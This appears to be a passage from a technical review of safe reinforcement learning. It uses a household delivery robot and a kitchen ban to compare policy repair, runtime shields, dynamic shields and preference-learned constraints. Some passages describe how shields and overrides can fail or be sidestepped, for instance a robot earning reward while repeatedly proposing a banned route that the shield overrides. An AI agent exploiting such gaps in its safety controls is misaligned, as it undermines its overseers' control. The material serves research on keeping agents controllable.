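Gradient training pushes a network towards compliance without guaranteeing it. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the requirement to a mathematical solver. The network in the paper controls a powered ankle prosthesis, using readings from sensors on the leg to output an ankle angle. It learned by imitating a healthy person's recorded steps, not through reinforcement learning, but the repair method doesn't depend on how the network learned.

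The method, NNRepLayer, edits one layer of the network and leaves the rest fixed. Developers supply a list of inputs, including some for which the output breaks the requirement. The solver then chooses new weights for that layer to minimise

squared error on the listed inputs + largest change to any weight

subject to the requirement holding for every listed input. Any solution that satisfies these constraints is guaranteed to fix all the listed cases, even if it isn't the best possible solution.

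The calculation is slow because the solver must work out, for each listed input, which of the affected hidden nodes are on and which are off. A node that is on passes on its positive value unchanged, and one that is off turns its negative value into zero. Editing the last hidden layer of a network with 32 nodes per layer for 150 inputs involves 32 × 150 = 4,800 on–off variables.

Majd and colleagues compared NNRepLayer with fine-tuning and retraining on three requirements. The first kept the ankle angle within a range, the second limited how fast it could change, and the third excluded certain combinations of thigh and ankle angles. The table gives the share of violations that each method fixed, the share of previously good test outputs that it broke, and the running time.

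| Requirement | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle range | 99% / 0.09% / 233 s | 97% / 0.95% / 25 s | 98% / 0.65% / 127 s |
| Rate of change | 98% / 0.19% / 112 s | 88% / 2.47% / 8 s | 98% / 0.28% / 101 s |
| Excluded combinations | 93% / 0.11% / 480 s | 72% / 0.27% / 18 s | 76% / 0.12% / 180 s |

For the first two requirements, retraining did nearly as well as the solver. The solver did clearly better on the third, which required the ankle angle to be either below or above a forbidden band. For fine-tuning and retraining, people had to write down an acceptable output for each violation, so they had to pick a side of the band. The solver could use whichever side fitted the rest of the network better, which may explain its advantage. Fine-tuning was always much faster but less reliable.

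The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, which is why NNRepLayer fixed fewer than 100% of violations in the test data. To cover a whole range of inputs, Majd and colleagues add a verifier, a program that searches for remaining violations and sends them back to the solver. If this loop ends, the requirement holds throughout the range, but it may never end. In a test of the angle range, three rounds made every tested input robust to small changes.

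Larger networks are harder to repair. With 256 nodes in each hidden layer and 1,000 listed inputs, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver at a 10-hour limit, before it had finished searching for the best weights. The best valid solution it had found by then fixed all the violations. Editing fewer nodes can save time. On a network with 64 nodes per layer, a full repair took 6 hours, while editing 10 selected nodes for 30 minutes gave a result almost as good. But some random selections of nodes allowed no valid repair.

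Weight editing could enforce the kitchen rule at listed positions near the door. But the solver doesn't take delivery times into account, so it would not search for the best permitted route. The developers could bring the return to 12 by requiring the network to prefer the bedroom when the agent is in the hall, but they would have to work out that route themselves first.

### Guiding the robot with added rules

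*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that improves an agent's behaviour without changing its network. It is based on the observation that a policy may have learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in a similar one. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent may have learned not to go north into a wall but still try to go east into one.

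LEGIBLE records the agent's choices and extracts simple rules from them, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". Developers then describe symmetries of the game, for instance that rotating the maze by 90 degrees should rotate the correct action with it. LEGIBLE uses these symmetries to generate new rules and tests which of them raise the agent's reward. During play, if the applicable rules recommend exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated return among those the rules don't forbid.

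Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. They compared it with the original policies and with policies trained for twice as long. The average rewards below come from four of the eleven environments.

| Environment | Original | With added rules | Twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
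| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The added rules did better than the extra training in all eleven environments, though only slightly at the intersection. The paper reports a largest improvement of about 273%, but the averages for the fast highway give about 303%.

Repairing a policy without retraining still takes computation. In the small Pac-Man level, the program tested about 105 sets of rules for 250 games each, or roughly 26,000 games, and only 13% of those sets revealed a weakness in the policy. LEGIBLE also looks for rules that raise the existing reward, so it would never find the owner's kitchen rule, which lowers the best possible return. The owner has to supply that rule.

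*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets users supply such corrections themselves. In a clone of Super Mario Bros., a user pauses the game where the character does something unwanted, then selects the relevant features of the situation, a better action and a goal, such as killing an enemy. The program trains in a small environment built from this description, with the chosen goal as the only reward, and then changes the policy in all matching situations. Computing such a patch took 5 to 30 seconds. Training new policies with a changed reward took 3 to 7 hours, and none of the eight tested fixed all three prepared faults.

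In a study with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, 12 got the character through the level, but only 8 could make all the changes they wanted. Patches with contradictory goals for similar situations could also cause new unwanted behaviour. The speed depends on describing the game with a few features that each take only a few values, which lets the program look up the matching states and change the policy there. A similar patch to a neural network would be much harder to confine to the matching states.

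### When the robot itself changes

A shield and a policy can both become outdated when the robot's hardware changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested whether to update the shield, the policy or both. They used a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle that accelerates, brakes and turns. In each episode, it had up to 150 steps to reach a goal among 10 round obstacles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, a collision lost 10, and progress towards the goal earned smaller rewards. The shield kept the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance:

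braking distance = m v² / (2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force.

Stolz and colleagues trained five policies behind the shield for 2 million steps each, with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and each force from 0.5 to 3.5. At each setting, they ran every policy for 100 episodes under four conditions:

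- no update to the shield or the policy
- an updated shield with the old policy
- an updated shield and 200,000 steps of fine-tuning
- an updated shield and 2,000,000 steps of retraining from scratch

These experiments changed the robot's physics but not the user's preferences. The vehicle still had to reach the same kind of goal and avoid the same kind of obstacle, so the results are only indirect evidence about a request like the kitchen rule.

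The paper plots reward and the rates of goals reached, collisions and interventions, and describes the main differences, but doesn't list exact values. With no update, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy, because the old shield underestimated the stopping distance. At a speed of 2, the formula gives the original vehicle a stopping distance of 1 unit. If its braking force falls from 2 to 0.5, it needs 4 units, but the old shield still allows for only 1. Updating the shield eliminated collisions at every setting. This took no training, because the program only had to put the new values into the formulas.

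The updated shield also affected how well the vehicle did its task. With weak brakes, the shield kept the vehicle farther from obstacles and intervened more often. With strong brakes, it gave the vehicle more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. A higher accelerating force slightly reduced performance. Fine-tuning and retraining both improved the reward and the goal rate in that setting, but made little difference in most others.

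Updating the shield was essential for this vehicle, but updating the policy was mostly optional. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task and expect larger effects in more complex systems. Unlike the delivery robot's policy, these policies had also trained behind a shield from the start, so they had already learned to work with one.

The intervention rate was a poor measure of performance. A lighter vehicle or a stronger engine led to more interventions, yet the reward and the goal rate stayed the same or improved. Stolz and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy by its reward together with task-specific measures. The delivery robot's 96% override rate is a reason to check its deliveries, but the repair should aim to recover the one point of return that the robot lost.

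### Recovering the missing point

To get from 11 to 12, the robot has to learn that the bedroom is now the best route. The developers can leave the shield on and resume reinforcement learning with the original delivery reward. The shield also speeds up collecting data on deliveries that avoid the kitchen, because every delivery now does. At one step per second and an average of 9 steps per delivery, the robot can record 100 of them in 15 minutes, instead of the almost three hours it needed without the shield.

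The effect of training follows from the formula for anchored fine-tuning, with the return in place of the penalty. Each route's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(return / β)

where β is the anchor strength. The shield sets the kitchen's probability to zero, so only the other two routes matter. With β = 4, each round multiplies the ratio of bedroom to garden trips by exp((12 − 8) / 4), or about 2.7. If each round starts from the latest policy, the results are as follows.

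| Round | Bedroom | Garden | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 25% | 11.00 |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 11.56 |
| 2 | 96% | 4% | 11.83 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 11.93 |

A real network would need more data, because it has to estimate the returns and may drive badly on routes it has rarely used. But it would still be training toward the right policy. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* applies to this new phase of training if the learning algorithm converges, the filter blocks only unsafe actions, and the same filter stays on afterwards. In the paper's simulated tests, agents trained this way had no violations during training and performed at least as well as agents without a filter.

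Developers also have to decide which action gets credit for the reward. Suppose the policy proposes the kitchen, the shield substitutes the bedroom, and the robot earns 12. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes between treating the shield as part of the environment, which credits the 12 points to the kitchen proposal, and treating it as part of the policy, which credits them to the bedroom route the robot took. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the critic learn from the executed action. This is useful for the delivery robot because the bedroom route is worth 12 with any shield that permits it, whereas proposing the kitchen is worth 12 only while the shield replaces it with the bedroom.

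The robot's return can recover without ending the overrides, because under the first design the robot could earn its 12 points while still proposing the kitchen on every delivery. A penalty of 1 per override would make that proposal worth only 11.

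## Changing the shield's rules while the agent runs

Suppose the developers have repaired the delivery robot's policy, so that it now takes the bedroom route on nearly every trip. Then the owner asks it to stay out of the bedroom as well. The kitchen shield can't enforce this request because it is a list of permitted moves that a program computed for one rule, and the bedroom is safe under that rule.

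Editing a shield's list of permitted moves by hand is risky. Deleting every move into the bedroom may leave some places with no permitted move, and other places may lead only to those dead ends. Lifting the kitchen rule by hand is no easier, because the shield also blocks the service corridor and the list doesn't record that the kitchen was the reason. Developers therefore have to recompute an ordinary shield whenever the rule changes.

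A computer can recompute the shield almost instantly for a house with a handful of rooms. The delay becomes a problem when the model is large or the agent makes several decisions per second. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of rules avoids the delay, but n rules have 2ⁿ combinations, so ten rules would need 1,024 shields and twenty would need more than a million.

### One shield for each rule

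Corsi and colleagues divide the work between preparation and use. Their dynamic shield covers a fixed list of possible rules, each of the form "always stay within this set of states". They call these rules atomic, because any selection of them can be in force at a given moment. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute a maximally permissive shield for each atomic rule.
2. When the rules in force change, keep only the places that lie in the winning region of every active rule. In each of these places, keep only the moves that all the active shields permit.
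3. Delete any place that has no moves left, then delete every move that could lead to a deleted place. Repeat until nothing changes.

Ten rules now need only ten shields. The last step is the same shrinking procedure that builds an ordinary shield, but runs faster because it starts with fewer moves.

Under the kitchen ban, the delivery robot can move from the hall to the bedroom or the garden. Under the bedroom ban alone, it could move to the kitchen, the corridor or the garden. Only the garden is allowed under both bans, so the combined shield sends the robot there and the return is 8. Every remaining place has a permitted move, so there are no dead ends to delete.

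Now suppose the garden door is locked on the hall side, but the robot can still push it open from the garden. The developers have built both atomic shields for this floor plan.

| Place | Kitchen ban permits | Bedroom ban permits | Both permit | After removing dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Bedroom | Kitchen, corridor | Nothing | Deleted |
| Garden | Hall, study | Hall, study | Hall, study | Study |
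| Study | Bedroom, garden | Kitchen, garden | Garden | Garden |

Together, the two rules block every way out of the hall, though either rule alone would leave one. The program therefore deletes the hall and then the move from the garden to the hall. Without the second deletion, the shield would let the robot drive into the hall and get trapped there.

The robot can now follow both rules forever by going back and forth between the garden and the study, but it can't collect another parcel. Corsi and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations, where the vehicle sometimes got stuck. As with the corridor, the hall would stay in the winning region if the robot could stand still.

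Combining shields this way blocks no more moves than recomputing the shield from scratch. Each atomic shield is maximally permissive, so a shield for both rules can allow only moves that both atomic shields allow. Corsi and colleagues prove that removing dead ends from these moves leaves the largest set that enforces both rules. For a continuous system, such as a vehicle that steers, their program divides positions and angles into a grid. The combined shield is then the most permissive one for the grid, but it may block some moves that are safe in reality.

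Removing a rule is simpler than adding one because the program leaves that rule's shield out of the combination. A robot in the winning region for both rules is always in the winning region for the remaining one.

### How long the change takes

Corsi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that could drive forwards, drive backwards and turn. The vehicle moved among stationary obstacles and detected them only within 1 unit in each direction. The program divided this visible square into cells and prepared one atomic shield per cell, with the rule "never enter this cell". It could then represent any arrangement of obstacles as a set of forbidden cells. Even the coarsest grid had 400 cells, so preparing a separate shield for every arrangement would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

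The same design could work for household requests. If each cell of the floor plan had its own atomic shield, an owner could draw a no-go area of any shape without the developers having to foresee it.

On a personal computer, preparation took about 3 minutes with cells 0.10 units wide, 7 minutes with cells of 0.08 and 19 minutes with cells of 0.06. Corsi and colleagues then ran 70 random navigation tasks at each grid size to compare the dynamic shield with recomputation at every step. The dynamic shield was almost always faster, and its advantage grew as the cells became smaller. The largest speed-up was about fivefold, with the finest grid.

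Adapting the shield still took up to a few seconds per step on average, while the simulated vehicle chose a new command every 0.1 seconds. A simulator can wait for the calculation, but a real vehicle with the same controls would have to slow down, stop or continue under the old shield. The test was more demanding than a household would be, because the visible obstacles could change with every movement, while an owner who adds one rule a week causes one such delay a week.

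### When the robot is already in the kitchen

Like any shield, a new one works only if the robot starts inside its winning region. In an unfamiliar building, an obstacle may come into view so late that the new shield permits no move from the robot's position. Corsi and colleagues deal with this by treating everything beyond the sensors' range as forbidden. Each shield therefore guarantees that the robot can stay safely within the area it has already seen.

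After each step, the program computes a shield for the new view. It switches to this shield only if the robot's position lies in the new shield's winning region. Otherwise it keeps the old shield, possibly for several steps. Corsi and colleagues prove that this procedure, called safe handover, always leaves the robot a safe action as long as the obstacles don't move.

The procedure fails if the kitchen ban arrives while the robot is in the kitchen. The kitchen is outside the new winning region, so the program would keep the old shield, which permits the kitchen. The robot could drive around in the kitchen indefinitely without triggering the switch to the new shield. The handover is safe in the unfamiliar building because the old shield already avoids every obstacle in its area. Banning the robot's current location is like making an obstacle appear underneath it, which the proof rules out.

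Developers therefore need a separate exit procedure. The robot can leave the kitchen for the hall or the study, and the program can switch on the new shield once the robot is outside. The robot unavoidably breaks the rule for a step or two. A robot in the corridor is a harder case, because it must cross the kitchen to get out. If a toddler is on the kitchen floor, the owner would do better to switch the robot off and carry it out.

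The robot may also move while the program is combining the shields. If this takes three seconds and the robot takes one step per second, it could get from the hall to the kitchen before the shield is ready. Blocking the kitchen door immediately would not be enough, because the robot could still enter the corridor. Pausing the robot during the calculation avoids both problems if it can stand still safely.

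### Adding places to visit

"Leave the kitchen and don't come back" is not an atomic rule in Corsi and colleagues' sense, since the robot starts out in the forbidden place. In temporal logic, the request is

F G ¬kitchen

where F means "at some point". From some point on, the robot must always be outside the kitchen. Anand and colleagues designed their shields, called STARs, for a wider class of rules that includes this one. The class also includes requirements that something must keep happening, such as "keep returning to the charging station".

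A STAR is based on a strategy template, which consists of three kinds of restriction on the robot's moves:

- The robot must never take an unsafe move.
- It may take a co-live move only a finite number of times.
- If it keeps returning to a place where a live group of moves begins, it must keep taking some move from that group.

To compute the template, the program needs a map of the states that each action can lead to. It doesn't need the probabilities of those outcomes, the reward or the policy's parameters. The policy must, however, give every available action some probability, because the shield works by adjusting those probabilities. If p(a) is the policy's probability for action a, its new weight is

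- 0 if the action is unsafe
- p(a) − γn if it is co-live and the robot has already taken it n times
- p(a) + γn if it belongs to a live group and the robot has passed up the group n times since last using it

Here γ is the enforcement parameter (not a discount factor), which sets how strongly the shield pushes the robot to comply. The program sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes actions whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again.

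Suppose the charging station is in the garden and the garden door is unlocked again. The robot still has its original policy, which moves from the hall to the kitchen with probability 96%, to the bedroom with 3% and to the garden with 1%. The live group contains only the move from the hall to the garden. Before the program applies the threshold, the probability of this move is (0.01 + γn) / (1 + γn).

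| Trips since the last charge | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 6% | 34% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 51% | 91% |

The threshold θ makes a very likely option certain by ruling out options whose probability falls below it. With γ = 1 and θ = 5%, the kitchen's probability falls below the threshold after 19 trips without a charge, so the robot must go through the garden on the 20th. The user can change γ while the robot is running, for instance by raising it when the battery is low.

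Anand and colleagues also built an interface for adding rules during a run. A user can put up walls, mark tiles that the robot must eventually stop visiting, and mark others that it must keep visiting. The program then recomputes the shield, merging the templates for the different rules and resolving any conflicts between them. If somebody locks a door, the program can also mark the blocked move as unsafe.

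The guarantee for an added rule holds only if the robot is in the combined winning region when the rule is added. If the robot is already in the kitchen, the shield therefore can't guarantee "never in the kitchen", but it can guarantee "eventually stop visiting the kitchen". This weaker rule still allows some visits. The weight of the move from the hall to the kitchen falls from 0.96 to zero after ten uses with γ = 0.1, and after one use with γ = 1. Developers could use the weaker rule until the robot has left the kitchen and then switch to the strict one.

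Adding a place to visit is usually easier than adding a place to avoid. If a robot can always retrace its path, it can reach the new place from anywhere it is allowed to be, so the winning region doesn't shrink. The one-way flap into the corridor breaks this assumption because the robot can't go back through it.

In their main experiment, Anand and colleagues trained robots to collect reward in 383 random grid worlds, between 5 and 13 cells wide, and then required them to keep visiting another region. They compared STARs with simply making the policy more random, so that the robot reaches the region by accident. For a similar average reward, STARs produced far more visits. Raising γ increased visits but reduced reward, and the loss was greater when the required region was far from the reward region. The comparison is a modest test, because random wandering is a weak baseline and the researchers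 could not obtain the software for the most similar shields. They also did not measure the time needed to add a rule.

Another experiment used a moon-landing simulation in which the original policy landed safely but not always on the pad. The shield added the requirement to land on the pad. A shield that only prevented crashes would not have been enough, because it would have allowed safe landings elsewhere.

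### When the surroundings break the shield's assumptions

A shield's rules may also need to change because the environment no longer behaves as the designers assumed. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents a system for this case. GR(1) is a part of temporal logic in which a specification requires the agent to satisfy certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. This restricted form keeps the computation manageable.

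The paper's simplest example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no correct action. The system then pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

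1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two dangers never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the second program produces an example of how the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses it to weaken a guarantee.
4. The second program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

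In the mine, the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane. In tests where high water and methane could occur together, the agent with the adaptive shield always satisfied the repaired rules. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had followed the rules throughout training but succeeded in only about 1% of test episodes.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The submarine used one unit of oxygen per step during training, but in testing it used two per step once its supply had fallen to 48. The results are averages over five training runs.

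| Method | Reward in training | Reward in testing | Test episodes without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Static shield | 224.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 261.8 | 75.6 | 100% |
| Adaptive shield | 224.6 | 58.8 | 100% |
| CPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.1 | 22.5 | 100% |

The static shield failed because it let the submarine stay down too long. At the greatest depth, 92 units, the submarine needs 23 steps to surface at 4 units per step. A shield that assumes normal oxygen use can therefore let it stay there until it has about 24 units of oxygen left. When oxygen use doubles, that supply lasts 12 steps, in which the submarine climbs only 48 units.

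The constrained agents survived because they had learned to be very cautious, which also explains their low reward in training. Their caution happened to leave enough margin for the faster oxygen loss, but it didn't help in the mine. The adaptive shield earned more than twice as much reward in testing as either constrained method, but this difference is uncertain because the standard errors are large. The shield averaged 58.8 (standard error 20.4), and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 22.5 (standard error 12.4).

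The 100% score for the adaptive shield covers only the oxygen rule. In one recorded repair, the system also dropped two requirements that the submarine keep rescuing divers, because it could no longer meet them safely. This was sensible in the game, but a household robot would need instructions about which rules it may relax. If it can't both deliver parcels and stay out of the kitchen, the owner may not want a program to choose between them.

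The system can't add the owner's kitchen ban. It responds to broken assumptions rather than requests. The paper also proves that each repair leaves the assumptions and guarantees the same or weaker, whereas a new ban would make them stricter.

### A moving target under a fixed rule

The word "dynamic" can also mean that the target moves while the rule stays the same, as in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026). In one of the paper's simulations, an agent has to visit either of two moving charging stations at least once in every 90 time steps. The agent has access to each station's current position and maximum speed, but not its future path.

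The controller keeps track of how much time the agent can spare before it must set off. For a single station, the spare time is

b = τ − (d + v_station τ) / (v_agent − v_disturbance)

where τ is the time left, d the distance to the station, and the three values of v are the maximum speeds of the station, the agent and any disturbance that pushes the agent off course. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a station 20 metres away. The station moves at up to 0.2 metres per second, the robot at up to 1, and the disturbance at up to 0.2. In the worst case the robot has to cover 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 metres at 0.8 metres per second, which takes 40 seconds. It therefore has 20 seconds to spare. As the spare time runs out, the controller corrects the robot's commands more strongly to send it towards the station.

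The agent satisfied this rule 99.56% of the time during training. On a harder task, which required regular charging and visits to two randomly moving targets within set periods, the rate was 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals, because the controller relaxes a deadline when the agent can't move fast enough to meet it. Both constrained agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to leave the area where they earned it.

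Yüksel and colleagues fix these rules before training begins and enforce them from the start. Their method can handle a charging station that moves around the house, but the simulations did not test whether it can accept a new rule during a run. It also assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, which a robot that has to turn first can't do.

### Same rule, different floor

Waxing the kitchen floor changes what happens when the robot brakes near the door, but it doesn't change the owner's rule. Engineers call this a change in the system's dynamics, and several adaptive shields deal with such changes. Stolz and colleagues' unicycle was an easy case because the program received the new mass and braking force directly. A robot on a newly waxed floor has to work out the change from its own movements.

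Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a shield for hidden changes in properties such as friction or gravity. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that the developers have trained in advance:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

As the robot moves, the program adjusts the weights b₁ to b_k to fit the robot's recent movements. This takes only a small calculation and no retraining. On the waxed floor, the first few slides would change the weights, and the predicted stopping distance would grow. The shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and rejects those that would come within a safety margin of danger. It sets that margin based on the errors in its earlier predictions.

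Kwon and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with, with only a modest increase in running time. Their theory relates prediction errors to the average rate of unsafe events, so it suits a limit on that rate better than a rule that must never be broken. The robot also has to slide a little before the program can detect that the floor has changed.

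In the tests by Brorholt et al., only the shield's estimates of the environment's probabilities changed, while the rule and the environment stayed the same. By default, the program recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes. In three of the five test environments, updating the shield temporarily reduced the agent's reward. The updated shield blocked different actions, so the agent in effect had to adapt to a new environment.

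That result is also relevant to new rules. Brorholt et al.'s agents recovered because they were still learning, and a frozen policy would not recover by itself. Updating the shield more often did not reliably raise the reward. In a task with a dangerous gravity well, agents whose shield changed every 250 episodes never crashed but ended with an average reward of −2.32. Agents whose shield changed every 2,000 episodes ended with an average of 12.92, but 8.2% of their episodes were unsafe. In a task with sinkholes, the more frequent updates gave the higher reward, 78.71 compared with 57.93.

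A dynamic shield can take longer to adapt to a new floor than to a new rule. Corsi and colleagues' program computes every atomic shield from the same model of how the vehicle moves. If the owner bans another area, the program only has to combine shields it already has. But if the floor becomes more slippery than the model allows for, all those shields are out of date, and the developers have to repeat the whole preparation before they can rely on the shields for the owner's next request. This preparation took 3 to 19 minutes in the tests.

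## Where both methods fall short when preferences change

A dynamic shield can enforce a new ban within seconds if the developers have prepared for it. But the owner who finds the delivery robot a nuisance while cooking hasn't banned anything. They would rather have the kitchen to themselves, they mind more on some days than on others, and they would accept the robot there if the detour took too long. The claim that neither constrained nor shielded reinforcement learning copes well with such wishes combines five complaints:

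- Training takes too long.
- A shield can permit or forbid an action, but it can't rank the permitted ones.
- The ranking among permitted actions therefore still comes from the old training.
- The policy may have had little practice at whatever remains permitted.
- Somebody first has to find out what the user wants.

### How often the owner changes their mind

Whether training is too slow depends on how often the owner's wish changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used a method that learns a constraint from people's judgements and trains a policy to respect it. Each run took about 5 hours. Suppose the delivery robot's developers also need 5 hours. If the owner changes their mind once a month, the robot follows an outdated wish for 5 hours out of 720, or 0.7% of the time. If they change it every 12 hours, this rises to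 42%. If they change it every hour, each new policy is out of date before its training ends.

The delay from retraining is therefore a serious problem when the owner's wishes change with their mood, but a minor one when they change with the seasons. A faster simulator shortens the delay. Developers can also train one policy in advance for a range of preferences, so that changes within that range need no further training.

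### Turning a preference into bans

Let v be the owner's penalty for each kitchen step and w the penalty for each bedroom step. The kitchen route is then worth 16 − 2v, the bedroom route is worth 12 − 3w, and the garden route is still worth 8.

| Penalties (v, w) | Kitchen | Bedroom | Garden | Best route | Bans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | 10 | 10.5 | 8 | Bedroom | Kitchen |
| (3, 2) | 10 | 6 | 8 | Kitchen | None |
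| (5, 2) | 6 | 6 | 8 | Garden | Kitchen and bedroom |

The last column assumes that the robot picks the permitted route with the highest original return, but the old policy doesn't do this reliably. With the kitchen closed, it sends a quarter of deliveries through the garden, so the first row would need a garden ban too.

Between the first row and the second, the owner's objection to the bedroom grows, while their objection to the kitchen stays the same. The right response is to lift the kitchen ban, although the owner has said nothing about the kitchen. Someone turning "I mind the bedroom more now" into a rule would more naturally keep the kitchen ban and add a bedroom ban. The robot would then take the garden route, worth 8, instead of the kitchen route, worth 10. Somebody has to work out the best route before choosing the right bans, so the shield only enforces a solution that has already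 been found.

Some changes in preference don't require new rules. The kitchen route is best whenever v is below both 4 and 2 + 1.5w. If an owner's preferences move from (v, w) = (3, 2) to (3, 10), the owner minds the bedroom five times as much, but the robot should still take the kitchen route. Near the boundary, a small change in preference can change the best route. When w is 0.5, the best route switches from the kitchen to the bedroom as v rises past 2.75.

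Bans also stay in force when circumstances change. Suppose the owner's penalties are (5, 2), and rain lengthens the garden route from 12 steps to 16, which lowers its return to 4. The kitchen and bedroom routes now have higher returns, at 6 each. A robot that weighs the penalties against the delivery reward would switch to one of these routes without further instructions, but a robot under two bans would keep using the garden route until someone lifted a ban. The developers could write an exception for rain, but they would need another for every other circumstance that can change the ranking of the routes.

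### Editing a specification instead of a policy

Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose to store the requirements in a knowledge graph outside the policy. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts and rules, linked by named relations, that people can read and edit. Theirs has three parts:

- Applicability rules state when an action makes sense, such as putting an item in the dishwasher only if it is dishwasher-safe.
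- Hard constraints are hard rules, such as the kitchen ban.
- Soft preferences cover wishes such as avoiding noisy actions at night.

The agent consults the graph at every step. If someone adds a hard constraint, the program blocks the forbidden actions as a pre-shield does, so the edit applies to the next decision. A soft preference instead changes the reward:

r_G(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

where r is the original reward, c the cost that the preference attaches to an action, and λ the weight of that cost. The owner of the delivery robot could enter v and w directly, and nobody would have to translate them into bans.

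But a frozen policy doesn't use a reward to choose actions, so this edit has no effect until someone trains the policy again or a program reweights its actions. Khandelwal and colleagues mention reweighting as an option, with the preference breaking ties among permitted actions. For the delivery robot, a tie-breaker based only on penalties would favour the garden in all three rows of the table because the garden has no penalty, but it is the best route in just one. The program also needs to estimate how much reward and how many kitchen and bedroom steps lie ahead on each route, and the critic from the original training estimates only the reward.

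Khandelwal and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a preference edit may need limited fine-tuning if it substantially changes the relative values of actions, and that an edit which removes many actions can leave the policy performing poorly in regions it has barely explored. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because they are visible. An edit to the graph leaves a record of what changed and why, whereas after ordinary fine-tuning on new data, it is hard to tell whether the agent behaves differently because of the new requirement or a coincidence in the data.

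Their hard constraints can also fail, because the program checks only whether each action is itself forbidden. The proposed loop doesn't compute a winning region, so a kitchen ban would still let the robot into the service corridor. Khandelwal and colleagues list provable enforcement as an open problem, along with grounding, which means connecting a word such as "kitchen" to what the robot's sensors measure. If that connection is wrong, a correct edit may do nothing or cause the wrong behaviour.

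Khandelwal and colleagues present their proposal without experiments. They suggest that future tests measure success immediately after an edit, violations of the edited rules, and how performance recovers as the fine-tuning budget grows.

### Learning a constraint from people's judgements

An editable specification helps only if somebody knows what to write in it. The delivery robot can find the owner's favourite of the three routes by asking two questions, first comparing two routes and then comparing the winner with the third. But the answers don't reveal v and w. If the owner prefers the bedroom route to the kitchen route, the robot can conclude only that v is greater than 2 + 1.5w, which isn't enough to work out what the owner would want in the rain.

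Li and colleagues learn a constraint from two kinds of label. A person compares two recorded runs and also marks each as safe or unsafe. A network then assigns every run a cost Ĉ so that

probability of preferring run 1 = σ( Ĉ(run 2) − Ĉ(run 1) )

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons. It captures the order of the runs well but not the size of their costs, and a cost limit applies to the average size. Suppose three runs have true costs of 1, 2 and 3, and three others have costs of 1, 2 and 30. Both sets have the same order, but their averages are 2 and 11, so only one set meets a limit of 5. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often resemble the second set, because one collision tends to lead to others.

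They correct for this by training the network to place unsafe runs a certain distance above the safety threshold instead of just above it. The table shows results for a simulated robot that had to reach targets among obstacles, with a cost limit of 20.

| How the agent obtained the cost | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true cost (PPO-Lagrangian) | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Standard comparison model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
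| Li and colleagues' method | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| An earlier feedback method | 5.78 | 8.20 |

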